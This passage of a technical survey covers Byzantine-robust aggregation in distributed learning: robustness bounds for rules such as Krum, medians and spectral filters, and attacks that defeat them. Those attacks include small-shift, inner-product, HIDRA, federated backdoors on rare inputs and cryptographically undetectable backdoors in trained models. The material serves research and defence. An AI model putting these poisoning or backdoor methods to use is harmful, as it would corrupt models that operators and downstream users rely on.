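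With 20 participants, the floor is 0.06 for f = 1, 0.33 for f = 4, 0.75 for f = 6 and 4.5 for f = 9. At f = 10 the denominator is zero and no finite κ exists, because either half may be the honest one, as with the two pairs of thermometers. Given ten zeros and ten ones, a rule would have to output both 0, in case the zeros are honest, and 1, in case the ones are.

### Coefficients of the standard rules

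Allouah and colleagues also proved upper bounds for the standard rules. The table gives their formulas and the resulting values for 20 participants.

| Rule | Proven upper bound on κ* | f = 1 | f = 4 | f = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | None | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Trimmed mean | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 0.35 | 2.67 | 36 |
| Geometric median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 4.46 | 7.11 | 36 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 4.46 | 7.11 | 36 |
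| Krum | 6(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 6.33 | 8.00 | 18 |
| Floor for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.06 | 0.33 | 2 |

Because κ concerns squared distances, its square root gives the error in standard deviations of the honest inputs. At f = 4, the geometric median's output is at most 2.7 standard deviations from the honest average, and some inputs force an error of at least 0.58 standard deviations on any rule.

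The trimmed mean's bound approaches zero as the share of Byzantine participants shrinks, but the bounds for Krum and the two medians do not, which reflects a real weakness of those rules. Suppose ten honest participants send −1, ten send 1, and one Byzantine participant also sends 1. The honest average is 0 and the honest variance is 1. Krum and both medians output the majority value, 1, so their ratio is 1, although the floor for n = 21 and f = 1 is only 0.05. The trimmed mean drops one value from each end and outputs 1/19, for a ratio below 0.003.

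The order changes when almost half of the participants may be Byzantine. At f = 8, Krum has the lowest bound in the table and the trimmed mean ties for the highest finite one. These are only upper bounds, so the true coefficients could be in a different order. The coefficient κ also matters beyond a single round, because it multiplies the heterogeneity G² in the trained model's error guarantee.

### Tighter bounds for Krum and Multi-Krum

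Allouah and colleagues described their analysis as tight, but Bareilles and colleagues showed that it could be improved. For n = 20 and f = 4, they lowered Krum's upper bound from 8 to 7.77 and used a specific input to prove that its κ* is at least 1.29. For Multi-Krum with m = n − f, they placed κ* between 1.33 and 4.43.

The proof for Multi-Krum compares the honest variance with a version of the score that averages a contribution's squared distances to its n − f nearest contributions. An honest participant's score cannot exceed its average squared distance to the honest group, and the mean of these averages over the whole group is twice the honest variance. The m lowest scores therefore also average at most twice the honest variance.

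A contribution with a low score is also close to the honest average. Its n − f nearest contributions and the n − f honest ones share at least n − 2f members, since there are only n in total. A contribution that is close to its neighbours is therefore close to many honest contributions, even if it is Byzantine.

This argument limits Krum's error. Multi-Krum has a further advantage because it averages m selected contributions, which dilutes the effect of the Byzantine ones, of which there are at most f. When few of the n participants are Byzantine, the upper bound on Multi-Krum's error starts to fall once m exceeds about 17% of n, and it is lowest at m = n − f.

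The lower bound of 1.33 comes from an example in which four honest participants send −1, 12 honest participants send 0, and four Byzantine participants send a number just below 1. The Byzantine numbers are slightly closer to the zeros than the −1s are, so Multi-Krum keeps them and discards the −1s. It outputs almost 0.25, while the honest average is −0.25. An output of 0 would have had a quarter of the squared error.

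Practitioners preferred Multi-Krum because of experiments, which test only the attacks that someone thought to try. The proof shows that the damage from any possible attack is limited, even when participants have different data. An earlier proof of Multi-Krum's resilience had relied on the stricter assumptions of 2017.

The new bounds do not prove that Multi-Krum is better than Krum. The formulas give the two rules overlapping ranges for every n and f, including n = 20 and f = 4. Multi-Krum's upper bound at f = 4 is also higher than the trimmed mean's 2.67. Bareilles and colleagues leave the exact coefficients of the trimmed mean and both medians as an open problem.

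### Variance in many dimensions

All of these coefficients multiply the total variance, which is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. Suppose a model has a million parameters and sampling noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each. The total variance is then about a million, so an honest gradient typically lies about 1,000 away from the average. But the noise has a standard deviation of only 1 along any direction chosen in advance, and a rule with κ = 1 may still miss the honest average by 1,000 in that direction.

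A stricter criterion uses the variance in the worst single direction. For a direction v, a vector of length 1, the server could measure how far each honest gradient lies from the honest average along v and take the variance of those distances. The largest variance over all directions is λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together. The direction where it occurs is the top eigenvector. The stricter criterion is

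‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · λ_max(S)

The *Trilemma* paper introduced this version under the name "robust averaging". *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* calls it (f, κ)-robustness, the name Allouah and colleagues had already given to the total-variance version. Readers therefore need to know which variance κ multiplies to interpret its value. With a single parameter the two versions are identical, and the floor of f/(n − 2f) applies to both.

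The total variance can be up to d times λ_max, where d is the number of parameters. A rule with a good coefficient under the original definition may therefore have a coefficient up to d times larger under the stricter definition. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* estimates that the stricter criterion could improve guarantees by a factor of up to √d.

The number of participants also limits this gain. The deviations of n − f honest vectors from their average span at most n − f − 1 independent directions, so the total variance is at most n − f − 1 times λ_max. With 16 honest participants, the total variance is at most 15 times λ_max, even for a model with a billion parameters. In the million-parameter example, 16 honest gradients would have a λ_max of at least about 62,500, while the noise contributes only 1 in a direction chosen in advance. The stricter criterion therefore matters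 most when there are many participants.

### Averaging the tightest group

The *Trilemma* paper proposed smallest-maximum-eigenvalue averaging (SMEA), which meets the stricter criterion by exhaustive search. As in minimum-diameter averaging, the server compares every group of n − f contributions and averages the tightest group, but SMEA measures each group's spread by λ_max.

SMEA's guarantee has

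κ = (4f/(n − f)) · (1 + f/(n − 2f))²

which is 1.78 for n = 20 and f = 4. Since λ_max never exceeds the total variance, SMEA also satisfies the original definition with the same κ, and 1.78 is lower than any standard rule's bound at f = 4. When f is a small fraction of n, the formula gives about four times the floor.

The search makes SMEA as impractical as minimum-diameter averaging when there are many participants. Even with 20 participants and f = 4, there are 4,845 groups to check. The stated running time also includes a factor of d³ for finding the largest eigenvalue of a d × d matrix. When there are fewer participants than parameters, the server could avoid that factor by using the smaller matrix of inner products between contributions, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues, but it would still have to check every group.

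### Filtering one direction at a time

Statisticians had faced a similar choice between accuracy and speed for decades. The Tukey median, a generalisation of the median to many dimensions, has the best possible accuracy for normally distributed data but is NP-hard to compute, while fast coordinate-wise methods have errors that grow with the dimension. Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, trace the solution to two 2016 papers, one by Ilias Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and co-authors and one by Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala. Both gave polynomial-time algorithms, and for broad classes of distributions this line of work reduced the error from corrupted data to a level that does not grow with the dimension.

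The central idea, known as spectral filtering, is that a minority cannot move the average far without leaving a trace in the variance. Suppose that a fraction ε of the contributions lies at a distance a from the rest along some direction. They move the average by εa, but they also create a variance of at least ε(1 − ε)a² in that direction. If the largest variance in any direction is λ, then

(εa)² ≤ ελ/(1 − ε)

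The dimension does not appear in the bound. A small λ_max after removing a few contributions is therefore evidence that the average of the rest is close to the right one. Oliveira and colleagues call this evidence a spectral signature.

Filtering can detect a group of attackers even when each one looks ordinary. Suppose that 1,000 participants train a model with 100 parameters and that honest gradients have a standard deviation of 1 in each parameter, so a typical honest gradient is about 10 away from the honest average. Suppose also that 100 of the participants are Byzantine and that each sends a vector 10 away from that average, all in the same direction. None of these vectors is unusually distant, but together they shift the overall average by 1. They also raise the variance in their direction to about 9.9, compared with about 1 in other directions, so the top eigenvector of the covariance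 matrix points almost exactly toward them.

Early filters needed an upper bound on the honest covariance in advance, as *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) describes. A server training a neural network rarely has such a bound, because gradients change from round to round and the server doesn't know which are honest. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) removes this requirement with the covariance-bound agnostic filter (CAF), which needs only f.

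CAF starts by giving every contribution a weight of 1 and then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the weighted average, the largest variance in any direction and the top eigenvector.
2. If that variance is the lowest so far, save the average.
3. For each contribution, compute τᵢ, its squared distance from the average along the top eigenvector.
4. Multiply each weight by 1 − τᵢ/τ_max, where τ_max is the largest of these squared distances. The most distant contribution loses all its weight, and those near the average lose little.

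The filter stops when the total weight falls below n − 2f and returns the saved average with the lowest variance.

In the five-number example, the first average is 2.82. The 10 then loses all its weight, while the four honest numbers keep between 92% and 95% of theirs. The second average is 1.027, with a far smaller variance, so CAF saves it. Another reduction takes the total weight below 3, and CAF returns 1.027, compared with the honest average of 1.025.

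CAF's coefficient simplifies to 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)², which equals the trimmed mean's bound in the table and is 1.5 times SMEA's. For CAF, however, it multiplies only the variance in the worst direction. The guarantee holds for any f below n/2 but weakens quickly as f grows. With 20 participants, κ rises from 2.67 at f = 4 to 36 at f = 8.

Some other methods that adjust weights step by step fail at lower levels of corruption. Oliveira and colleagues report a 2022 result that, when a third or more of the data is corrupt, such a method can settle on weights that are arbitrarily far from the best, even though no small change would improve them. They proved guarantees for four reweighting methods when less than a third of the data is corrupt, and found the same threshold in numerical experiments with all four.

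### The cost of finding the direction

CAF removes at least one contribution in each pass, so it needs at most 2f passes. Building the full covariance matrix in every pass would be impractical. The small image classifier in CAF's experiments has 431,080 parameters, so the matrix would have about 186 billion entries.

The power method avoids building the covariance matrix. The server starts with an arbitrary vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the matrix, which turns the vector towards the top eigenvector. Each multiplication requires only inner products with the n contributions. This reduces CAF's running time from O(f(nd² + d³)) to O(fnd log d), which is linear in the number of parameters, d, apart from a logarithmic factor. If f is a fixed fraction of n, the running time still grows with the square of the number of participants, as Krum's does.

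*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) introduces RandEigen, a filter that removes that extra factor. Its running time is proportional to nd, apart from logarithmic factors, so it grows about as fast as that of averaging. RandEigen finds the top direction with a fast randomised procedure and stops once the result has settled, so it doesn't need a threshold calculated from clean data. In tests with 1,000 parameters, it ran about 15 times faster than earlier filtering, and with more than 8,000 it ran over 300 times faster.

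Lee and colleagues describe RandEigen as the first strong robust aggregator to run this quickly, although Oliveira and colleagues list nearly linear-time estimators among earlier theoretical work. Filters are unlikely to become much faster than the search for the top direction. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (2023) proves that, for certain constructed inputs, any rule with a dimension-independent guarantee can be used to find that direction with little extra computation.

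RandEigen is fast, but its guarantee is narrower. The proof holds only when fewer than one in 12 contributions are corrupt, which allows just one Byzantine participant out of 20. In experiments, the filter still worked when 20% of contributions were corrupt. It withstood ten attacks and reduced accuracy by at most two percentage points when there was no attack.

Allouah and colleagues compared CAF with older rules on two sets of small images, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, five of 15 participants were Byzantine. When these five trained on false labels, CAF reached about 90% accuracy, nearly the same as training without attackers, while the trimmed mean and the two medians reached just over 50% at best. CAF also did best when attackers reversed the sign of their gradients, at close to 80%. Multi-Krum matched CAF on Fashion-MNIST with false labels but did much worse in the other settings.

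These tests also added random noise to the gradients to protect privacy. This noise affects every coordinate, so it increases the total variance much more than the variance in any one direction, which favours CAF. The comparison is therefore good evidence for filtering in private training, but weaker evidence for its advantage elsewhere.

Even a filter with a perfect coefficient would limit only the error in each round. Lee and colleagues warn that an attacker might bias every update slightly, stay within the bound each time, and still succeed by the end of training.

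## How can hidden adversaries still do damage?

Robust rules discard or discount contributions that look extreme, so an attacker often does the most damage by sending values that look ordinary, such as the Byzantine 1.3 in the five-number example. The more the honest gradients differ, the more an attacker can distort the result without standing out. Attackers can also try to push the error in the same harmful direction every round.

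Early tests of robust rules mostly used attackers who sent enormous or random vectors. From 2018, researchers designed attacks that exploit the variation among honest participants' vectors. These attacks defeated several rules that had passed the early tests.

### A large error in one coordinate

In the earlier example of a model with a million parameters, sampling noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate puts an honest gradient about 1,000 from the honest average. A Byzantine gradient could match that average in every coordinate except one, where it is off by 1,000. It would be no farther from the average than an honest gradient, so a rule that compares only distances between whole gradients would have no basis for rejecting it. Yet if the noise is normally distributed, an honest gradient's largest error in any single coordinate is usually about 5.

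El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, proved that the leeway that existing rules gave attackers grows at least as fast as √d, where d is the number of parameters. They also pointed out that a proof of convergence offers little protection, because an attacker can use this leeway to make training converge to a useless model, in a nearly flat region where the loss is still high. Their attack succeeded in experiments on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

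Their remedy, Bulyan, first selects whole gradients and then trims individual coordinates. The server runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly, setting aside the gradient it picks each time, until it has n − 2f gradients. For each coordinate, it then averages the n − 4f selected values closest to their median. A gradient with one wildly wrong coordinate may survive the selection, but the trimming removes the wrong value. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that this reduces the attackers' leeway to the order of 1/√d. In their experiments, training with Bulyan went as well as if the server had used only honest gradients, although participants needed somewhat larger samples.

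Bulyan tolerates fewer Byzantine participants than Krum. The gradients it selects may include all f Byzantine ones, and trimming works only if most of the selected gradients are honest, so Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3 participants. With 20 participants, it tolerates four Byzantine ones, while Krum tolerates eight. At f = 4, Bulyan selects 12 gradients and averages only four values in each coordinate.

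### Small errors in every coordinate

Bulyan limits the error in each coordinate, but small errors in a million coordinates can still add up. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) studies attackers who all send the same vector, which differs slightly from the honest average in every coordinate.

Rules based on the median accept such a vector because some honest values usually lie farther out on the same side. With 24 attackers among 50 participants, the attackers' shared value becomes the median as soon as two honest values lie beyond it. According to Baruch and colleagues, the shift can then reach 1.75 standard deviations.

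Krum is vulnerable for a different reason. Two honest gradients both contain noise, so the squared distance between them is about 2dσ², where σ is the noise's standard deviation in one coordinate. The noise-free gradient, shifted by one standard deviation in every coordinate, is also at a squared distance of about 2dσ² from an honest gradient. If the attackers all send this shifted vector, their copies are at distance zero from one another, so their Krum scores are lower than the honest ones.

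Keeping the honest gradients secret doesn't prevent this attack. If all participants draw their data from the same distribution, the attackers can use their own data to estimate the average and spread of the honest gradients.

The experiments divided the training data among 51 participants. Without attackers, the CIFAR-10 model classified 59.6% of test images correctly. When 20% of the participants sent vectors shifted by one standard deviation, accuracy fell by 66% of its original value with Krum, 52% with Bulyan and 45% with a form of the trimmed mean. With Krum, this left accuracy at about 20%, twice what guessing would achieve. With only 5% of participants hostile, accuracy under Krum fell by a third.

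Plain averaging did best, with a drop of 28%, because it dilutes a small shift. In a similar MNIST test, 24% of the participants shifted their vectors by 1.5 standard deviations, which moves the average by only 0.36 standard deviations. A robust rule may instead use the attackers' vector almost unchanged. Bulyan can even increase the attackers' share. If it selects all 12 of them, they make up 12 of the 27 remaining gradients, or 44%. An operator still cannot go back to averaging, because a single attacker could control the result by sending a huge vector.

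The harm also depends on the task. When Baruch and colleagues shifted every participant's vector by half a standard deviation, with no defence in place, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 89.0% on MNIST and from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10. They attribute the difference to greater disagreement among honest participants on CIFAR-10, the harder task. Momentum, which averages each participant's gradients over many rounds, reduces this disagreement and so limits the harm attackers can do.

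### A small error in the wrong direction

A robust rule can stay close to the honest average and still make the model worse. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) gives a toy case with one parameter. Three honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two Byzantine participants send −4 and −2. The median of the five numbers is −0.1. An honest participant sent this value, but it has the opposite sign from the honest average, so the server moves the parameter in the direction that increases the loss.

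The median does not depend on how extreme the two Byzantine values are, but because both lie below the honest values, the median becomes the lowest honest value.

The median is still within its guarantee. Its squared error is 0.04, which is 1.5 times the honest variance of about 0.027, and the proven upper bound on this ratio for the median with n = 5 and f = 2 is 36. No rule can guarantee a ratio below 2, so switching to another rule cannot exclude an error of this size. The difficulty is that the honest values differ from one another by more than their average differs from zero.

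Xie and colleagues concluded that a guarantee should also cover direction. They proposed that the inner product of the true gradient and the rule's expected output must not be negative. (The inner product of two vectors is positive when they point to the same side.) For the coordinate-wise median with n = 2f + 1, they proved that attackers can violate this condition once the true gradient is smaller, in every coordinate, than

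σ/√(n − f − 1)

With 25 participants and 12 attackers, that is about 0.29σ. Like the noise condition in Krum's theorem, this makes the rule vulnerable late in training.

Krum ignores vectors far from the others, so attacking it requires small Byzantine vectors that point against the honest average but stay close to it. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with 25 participants, Xie and colleagues defeated the median with 12 attackers and Krum with 11, the largest numbers these rules allow. Krum's 2017 theorem guarantees an output in the same general direction as the true gradient, but with 25 participants and up to 11 attackers, it applies only if the noise is less than about a fifty-ninth of the gradient's length. Training runs would rarely meet that condition.

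### Filters that work in blocks

Spectral filters appeared to close most of these gaps, since their error bounds do not grow with the number of parameters. But until faster filters appeared in 2025, running one on a whole neural network took too long. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* estimates that finding the direction of largest variance takes about 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters. The time for an exact calculation grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so a single pass on a model with 320,000 parameters would take almost two months.

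Earlier implementations therefore cut each gradient into blocks of 1,000 coordinates and filtered every block separately, so the guarantee no longer covers the whole gradient. If attackers can cause an error of length b in each of c blocks, the errors are perpendicular and their total length is b√c. The total error can be about 18 times the error in one block for a model with 320,000 parameters (320 blocks), and about 41 times for one with 1.7 million.

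The attack, called HIDRA, keeps the variance in each block just below the threshold at which the filter starts removing contributions. Operators have to set that threshold well above the normal variance of honest gradients, or the filter would discard honest gradients too. In the implementation that Choudhary and colleagues tested, the threshold was about 4.5 times the estimated maximum variance, and the attackers could use the whole difference.

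The experiments had 100 participants with similar data, 20 of them hostile. HIDRA reduced MNIST accuracy from 94% to 7%, and accuracy fell by 70 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and 62 on CIFAR-10. The filter removed none of the hostile vectors. Earlier attacks had reduced accuracy by less than 5% in the same setting. When the attackers knew only their own gradients, HIDRA still reduced accuracy by 86 points on MNIST and 65 on Fashion-MNIST, but only 26 on CIFAR-10.

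These results are consistent with the theorems about filters, which concern a filter applied to the whole gradient, but an implementation can lose a guarantee through a seemingly minor engineering shortcut. HIDRA is also conspicuous, and its designers acknowledge that a defence designed for it could recognise its pattern.

Another reason for caution is that in most of these experiments, between a fifth and almost half of the participants were hostile, and attack rates in production systems may be far lower. Choudhary and colleagues cite a finding that older attacks of this kind hardly affect training when fewer than 1% of contributions are corrupt.

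### Backdoors

Operators can easily notice an attack that ruins a model, because its accuracy is poor. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model works normally on almost all inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose on a few particular ones.

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) planted backdoors that respond to ordinary features of a scene. An image classifier might label every car with a racing stripe as a bird, or a car's road-sign reader might mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign. The attacker doesn't have to alter the image when the model is in use, and once the advertisement is on display, it affects every car with that model.

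Against plain averaging, one participant selected in a single round was enough to plant a backdoor. It trained a model with the backdoor and enlarged its update so that the average was close to that model, much as a Byzantine participant can force any weighted sum to a chosen value. The joint model then gave the attacker's answer on 100% of the backdoor inputs. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, eight compromised participants achieved 50% success, whereas an attack through training data alone needed 400.

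Enlarging the update also makes the attack easier to stop. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which limiting the length of each update largely prevented the attack. It adds that the attack works only when the model has almost finished training and the attacker knows details such as the number of participants. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes the attack as highly effective but less realistic in practical systems.

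Robust rules are not a reliable answer, however. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum could make their attack stronger, since a server that selects a single contribution uses it without dilution. Baruch and colleagues also planted a backdoor with small shifts, using 12 attackers among 51 participants. The trigger was a bright square in the corner of an image. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

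| Rule | Accuracy on ordinary images | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, no attack | 59.6% | – |
| Averaging | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 51.9% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 52.5% | 95.1% |

An operator training a new model would not know what accuracy to expect, and so might not notice a loss of four to eight points. Averaging was safe only against this weaker version of the attack. With a stronger setting on MNIST, the backdoor succeeded every time under averaging.

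### Rare inputs

Wang and colleagues aimed their backdoors at inputs that hardly anyone else has. In one test, the attackers taught a CIFAR-10 classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes, which don't appear in CIFAR-10, as trucks. In another, they taught a classifier to read handwritten sevens from old Swedish church records as ones. The attacks needed only 0.5% to 1% of the participants to be hostile.

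Rare images help the attacker because few honest participants, if any, have similar images with the right labels, which would train the model to correct the mistake. When Wang and colleagues gave honest participants some of these rare images with correct labels, the backdoor became weaker, but it remained fairly strong when honest participants held half of them.

The strongest version of Wang and colleagues' attack kept every hostile update close to the current model. With careful tuning, it got past Krum, Multi-Krum, a geometric median, a limit on update length and a small amount of added noise. A simpler version corrupted only the attackers' training data and then followed the training procedure. On CIFAR-10, Krum and Multi-Krum generally stopped this version, but the geometric median and the length limit did not. Wang and colleagues do not claim that their attack defeats every defence.

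Krum succeeded against the simpler version, but it also excluded honest participants. In one test, ten of them held correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes, and Krum never selected an update from any of the ten. Multi-Krum selected their updates only when several of them took part in the same round. These participants are like the hospital with unusual patients. Their data could have corrected the backdoor, but Krum excluded it.

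No bound on average loss can solve this problem. If a share p of all inputs triggers a backdoor, then even if the model gets every one of them wrong,

error with the backdoor ≤ error without it + p

If an attack affects 1 in 100,000 inputs, it raises the error rate by at most 0.001 percentage points. A random test set of 10,000 images, the size used for MNIST and CIFAR-10, has only about a 10% chance of including any of the affected inputs. A few poisoned documents in a language model's training text can cause damage that is similarly hard to detect.

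A backdoor may not change the honest loss at all. If no honest participant has a picture of a Southwest plane, two models that differ only on such pictures have the same honest loss. A perfect training method, with ε = 0 in the formal guarantee, could therefore return either model.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Inspecting a finished model may not reveal problems introduced during training. Wang and colleagues proved that checking whether a neural network matches a given correct function on every input is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works for all networks. This result concerns the hardest cases and doesn't settle whether inspection would find a backdoor in a typical network.

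Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a trainer can deliberately create cases in which inspection fails. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company can hide a mechanism in the model that lets it turn any rejection into an approval by slightly changing the application, such as by altering the last digits of the amount requested. The bank tests the model on sample applications and finds nothing wrong.

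One way to build a backdoor uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. Without the key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the altered and original models differ, so testing cannot reveal the backdoor. Seeing some triggering inputs doesn't enable someone without the key to make new ones.

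Someone who can read the model's internal parameters might still notice the signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues built other backdoors for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used at the start. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can tell the resulting model from a clean one, even with all the parameters and training data.

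The trainer in these proofs controls all of training, far more than a minority of participants could, so the proofs do not show that a few Byzantine participants could plant such a backdoor through a robust rule. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable, because existing spectral methods look for the traces they leave. For distributed learning, the result mainly means that an operator who has lost control of training cannot count on finding the damage afterwards.

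Some defences do not require detecting the backdoor. The customer could require proof that the trainer ran the algorithm correctly with properly random numbers, but producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. Adding noise to each input before it reaches the model can disable a backdoor if the customer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. Further training is less promising because the signature-based backdoors can survive it.

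### Testing against a list of attacks

Krum withstood random and reversed gradients in 2017 but failed against the attacks of 2018 and 2019. Spectral filters withstood those later attacks but failed, when run in blocks, against HIDRA. Each successful attack was adaptive, meaning that its designers knew the defence and looked for its weak point. We therefore cannot infer that a defence will withstand new attacks because it withstood older ones. Experiments can only establish a lower bound on the possible damage, so an upper bound requires a proof.

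Comparing published tests is difficult as well. González and colleagues note that most results come from custom-written code, with different assumptions and measures of success. Their ByzFL library runs every rule under the same conditions and summarises the results in a worst-case score:

score = minimum over attacks of (highest test accuracy reached during training)

If a rule reaches 90% under one attack and 60% under another, its score is 60%, because a real attacker would choose the second attack. Averaging the two results to get 75% would hide this weakness. In one ByzFL example, with ten honest participants holding very different data and two Byzantine ones, the trimmed mean did well against a version of the small-shift attack but poorly against two others.

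ByzFL also makes two of its attacks, the small-shift attack and inner-product manipulation, partly adaptive. For each, the library tries several strengths and uses the one that moves the rule's output farthest from the honest average. This is a harder test than a fixed strength, but it adjusts only the strength. The library also chooses that strength by distance alone, and the toy case with the median shows that direction can matter more.

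The score depends on which attacks are tested. Adding an attack can lower it but never raise it, so two scores are comparable only if they come from the same list of attacks. The score can also overstate performance because it uses the best accuracy reached at any point in training. A model that reaches 80% and later collapses to 10% still scores 80%, although an operator without clean test data would not know when to stop training. Since the score measures overall accuracy, it would also miss a backdoor that affects only rare inputs.

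A filter's test results depend heavily on who chooses the attacks, as the 2025 evaluation of RandEigen shows. RandEigen withstood ten attacks in tests by Lee and colleagues, but only one of them, HIDRA, was designed to defeat filters with strong guarantees. HIDRA targets deterministic filters with a predictable threshold, whereas RandEigen is randomised and has no such threshold. Two of RandEigen's four designers, Kolluri and Saxena, had also helped to design HIDRA, so they knew the attack well, but the test was not independent. None of the ten attacks was made specifically for RandEigen. RandEigen's proof holds only under narrow conditions, but it also covers adaptive attackers, so it is stronger evidence than the ten test results.

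## How do guarantees survive thousands of training steps?

A robustness coefficient limits a rule's error in one round, but training takes thousands of rounds. Honest sampling noise mostly cancels out over time because its direction varies, whereas an attacker can push in the same direction every round. Suppose noise moves a parameter about 1 unit per round in a random direction, and an attacker adds 0.1 units per round in a fixed direction. After 100 rounds, each has typically moved the parameter about 10 units. After 10,000 rounds, the noise has typically moved it about 100 units and the attacker 1,000.

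If the loss is ½μθ², where μ is its curvature, a bias of b in every gradient moves the parameter until the true gradient cancels the bias. The parameter settles b/μ from the minimum, where the excess loss is b²/(2μ). Further training does not reduce this error, and a flatter loss makes it larger. The small shifts in *A Little Is Enough* can accumulate in this way.

### Why training needs a memory

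In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) proved that every method that ignores who sent what in earlier rounds has an error it cannot remove. Their theorem covers any method whose result stays the same when the participants' gradients are shuffled separately in each round. This includes the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan when they combine fresh gradients.

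For each such method, there is a bowl-shaped loss with curvature μ on which the expected excess loss is at least of order

(f/n) · σ²/μ

where σ² is the variance of the sampling noise in one honest gradient. For a run of t rounds, the theorem requires f ≥ 4(1 + ln t).

The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the server. Take 200 participants, f = 48, and σ = μ = 1. In the first, everyone is honest. A participant's gradient is usually θ, but 4% of the time its sample is unusual and the gradient is θ − 5. The average gradient is θ − 0.2, so the loss is lowest at θ = 0.2.

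In the second situation, 152 honest participants always send θ, so the honest loss is lowest at θ = 0. The 48 Byzantine participants imitate the unusual samples. In each round they draw a random number, about eight on average, from the distribution that chance would produce in the first situation, and that many of them send θ − 5. The server receives the same mixture of values in both situations, so its final answer must be at least 0.1 away from one of the two minima, whatever aggregation rule it uses. With these numbers, the theorem covers runs of almost 60,000 rounds.

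A server that kept records across rounds could tell the two situations apart. Over 100 rounds, each of the 200 participants in the first situation would send about four unusual gradients. In the second, 48 participants would send about 17 each, and the other 152 would send none.

Records of participants' past behaviour help only if the same participants remain Byzantine throughout training. If the Byzantine set can change each round, the lower bound applies to every method, even those with memory. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore assume fixed identities, and suggest registering participants in advance so that attackers cannot keep adopting new ones. *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* allows the Byzantine set to change every round, so defences that rely on participants' histories have no guarantee in that setting.

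The error is proportional to σ², so larger samples also reduce it. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) describes a method that restarts training in stages and increases the sample size. For strongly convex (bowl-shaped) losses, the number of sample gradients it needs matches the theoretical minimum. However, participants have to do more and more work per round.

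### Medians can fail without an attacker

Bias can persist even without an attacker. Suppose honest gradients follow a skewed distribution with density 3x⁻⁴ for x ≥ 1. Their mean is 1.5 but their median is about 1.26, so a server that uses the median makes the same error in every round, and adding participants does not close the gap.

Karimireddy and colleagues produced this failure on MNIST with 16 honest participants. They made each class of digit half as common as the one before, and each participant computed its gradient on a single image. Gradients from the same class resemble one another, so the median, the geometric median and Krum treated gradients from the rarer classes as outliers. All three rules stopped at about 75% accuracy, which is the share of images in the two most common classes. The trimmed mean did not have this limit because it still averages some of the less typical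 gradients.

Karimireddy and his co-authors think medians may still be adequate for standard image recognition with large samples, where the noise is nearly normal and the mean and median almost coincide. Unbalanced datasets and language tasks are riskier because their gradients often have long tails.

### Momentum

The remedy is for each participant to send a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one. A round then has three steps:

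1. The server sends the current parameters to all participants.
2. Each honest participant computes a gradient gᵢ on a new sample, updates its momentum by mᵢ(new) = β·mᵢ(old) + (1 − β)·gᵢ, and sends the result. Momentum starts at zero, and β lies between 0 and 1.
3. The server applies a robust rule to the n momentum vectors and updates the parameters.

With β = 0.99, momentum mainly reflects the last hundred or so gradients. If their noise is independent, its variance eventually falls to (1 − β)/(1 + β) = 1/199 of the original, and its standard deviation to about 1/14. Averaging does not shrink a constant bias. If an attacker constantly shifts gradients by one standard deviation, the shift looks ordinary among raw gradients but is about 14 standard deviations from the average among momentum vectors. To stay hidden, the attacker must make the shift about 14 times smaller, which also makes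 it much less harmful.

The server's rule still needs no memory of earlier steps, since each honest participant now sends a running average of its gradients. Participants must do this averaging themselves, because if the server applied momentum after aggregation, the attackers' bias would already be in the combined gradient. The guarantee holds even if Byzantine participants ignore the momentum formula.

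Averaging also makes skewed noise more symmetric, which reduces the median's bias. The drawback is that momentum includes gradients from earlier parameters. As Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, explain, a larger β brings honest vectors closer together but moves their average away from the current gradient. Their proof balances these effects by setting

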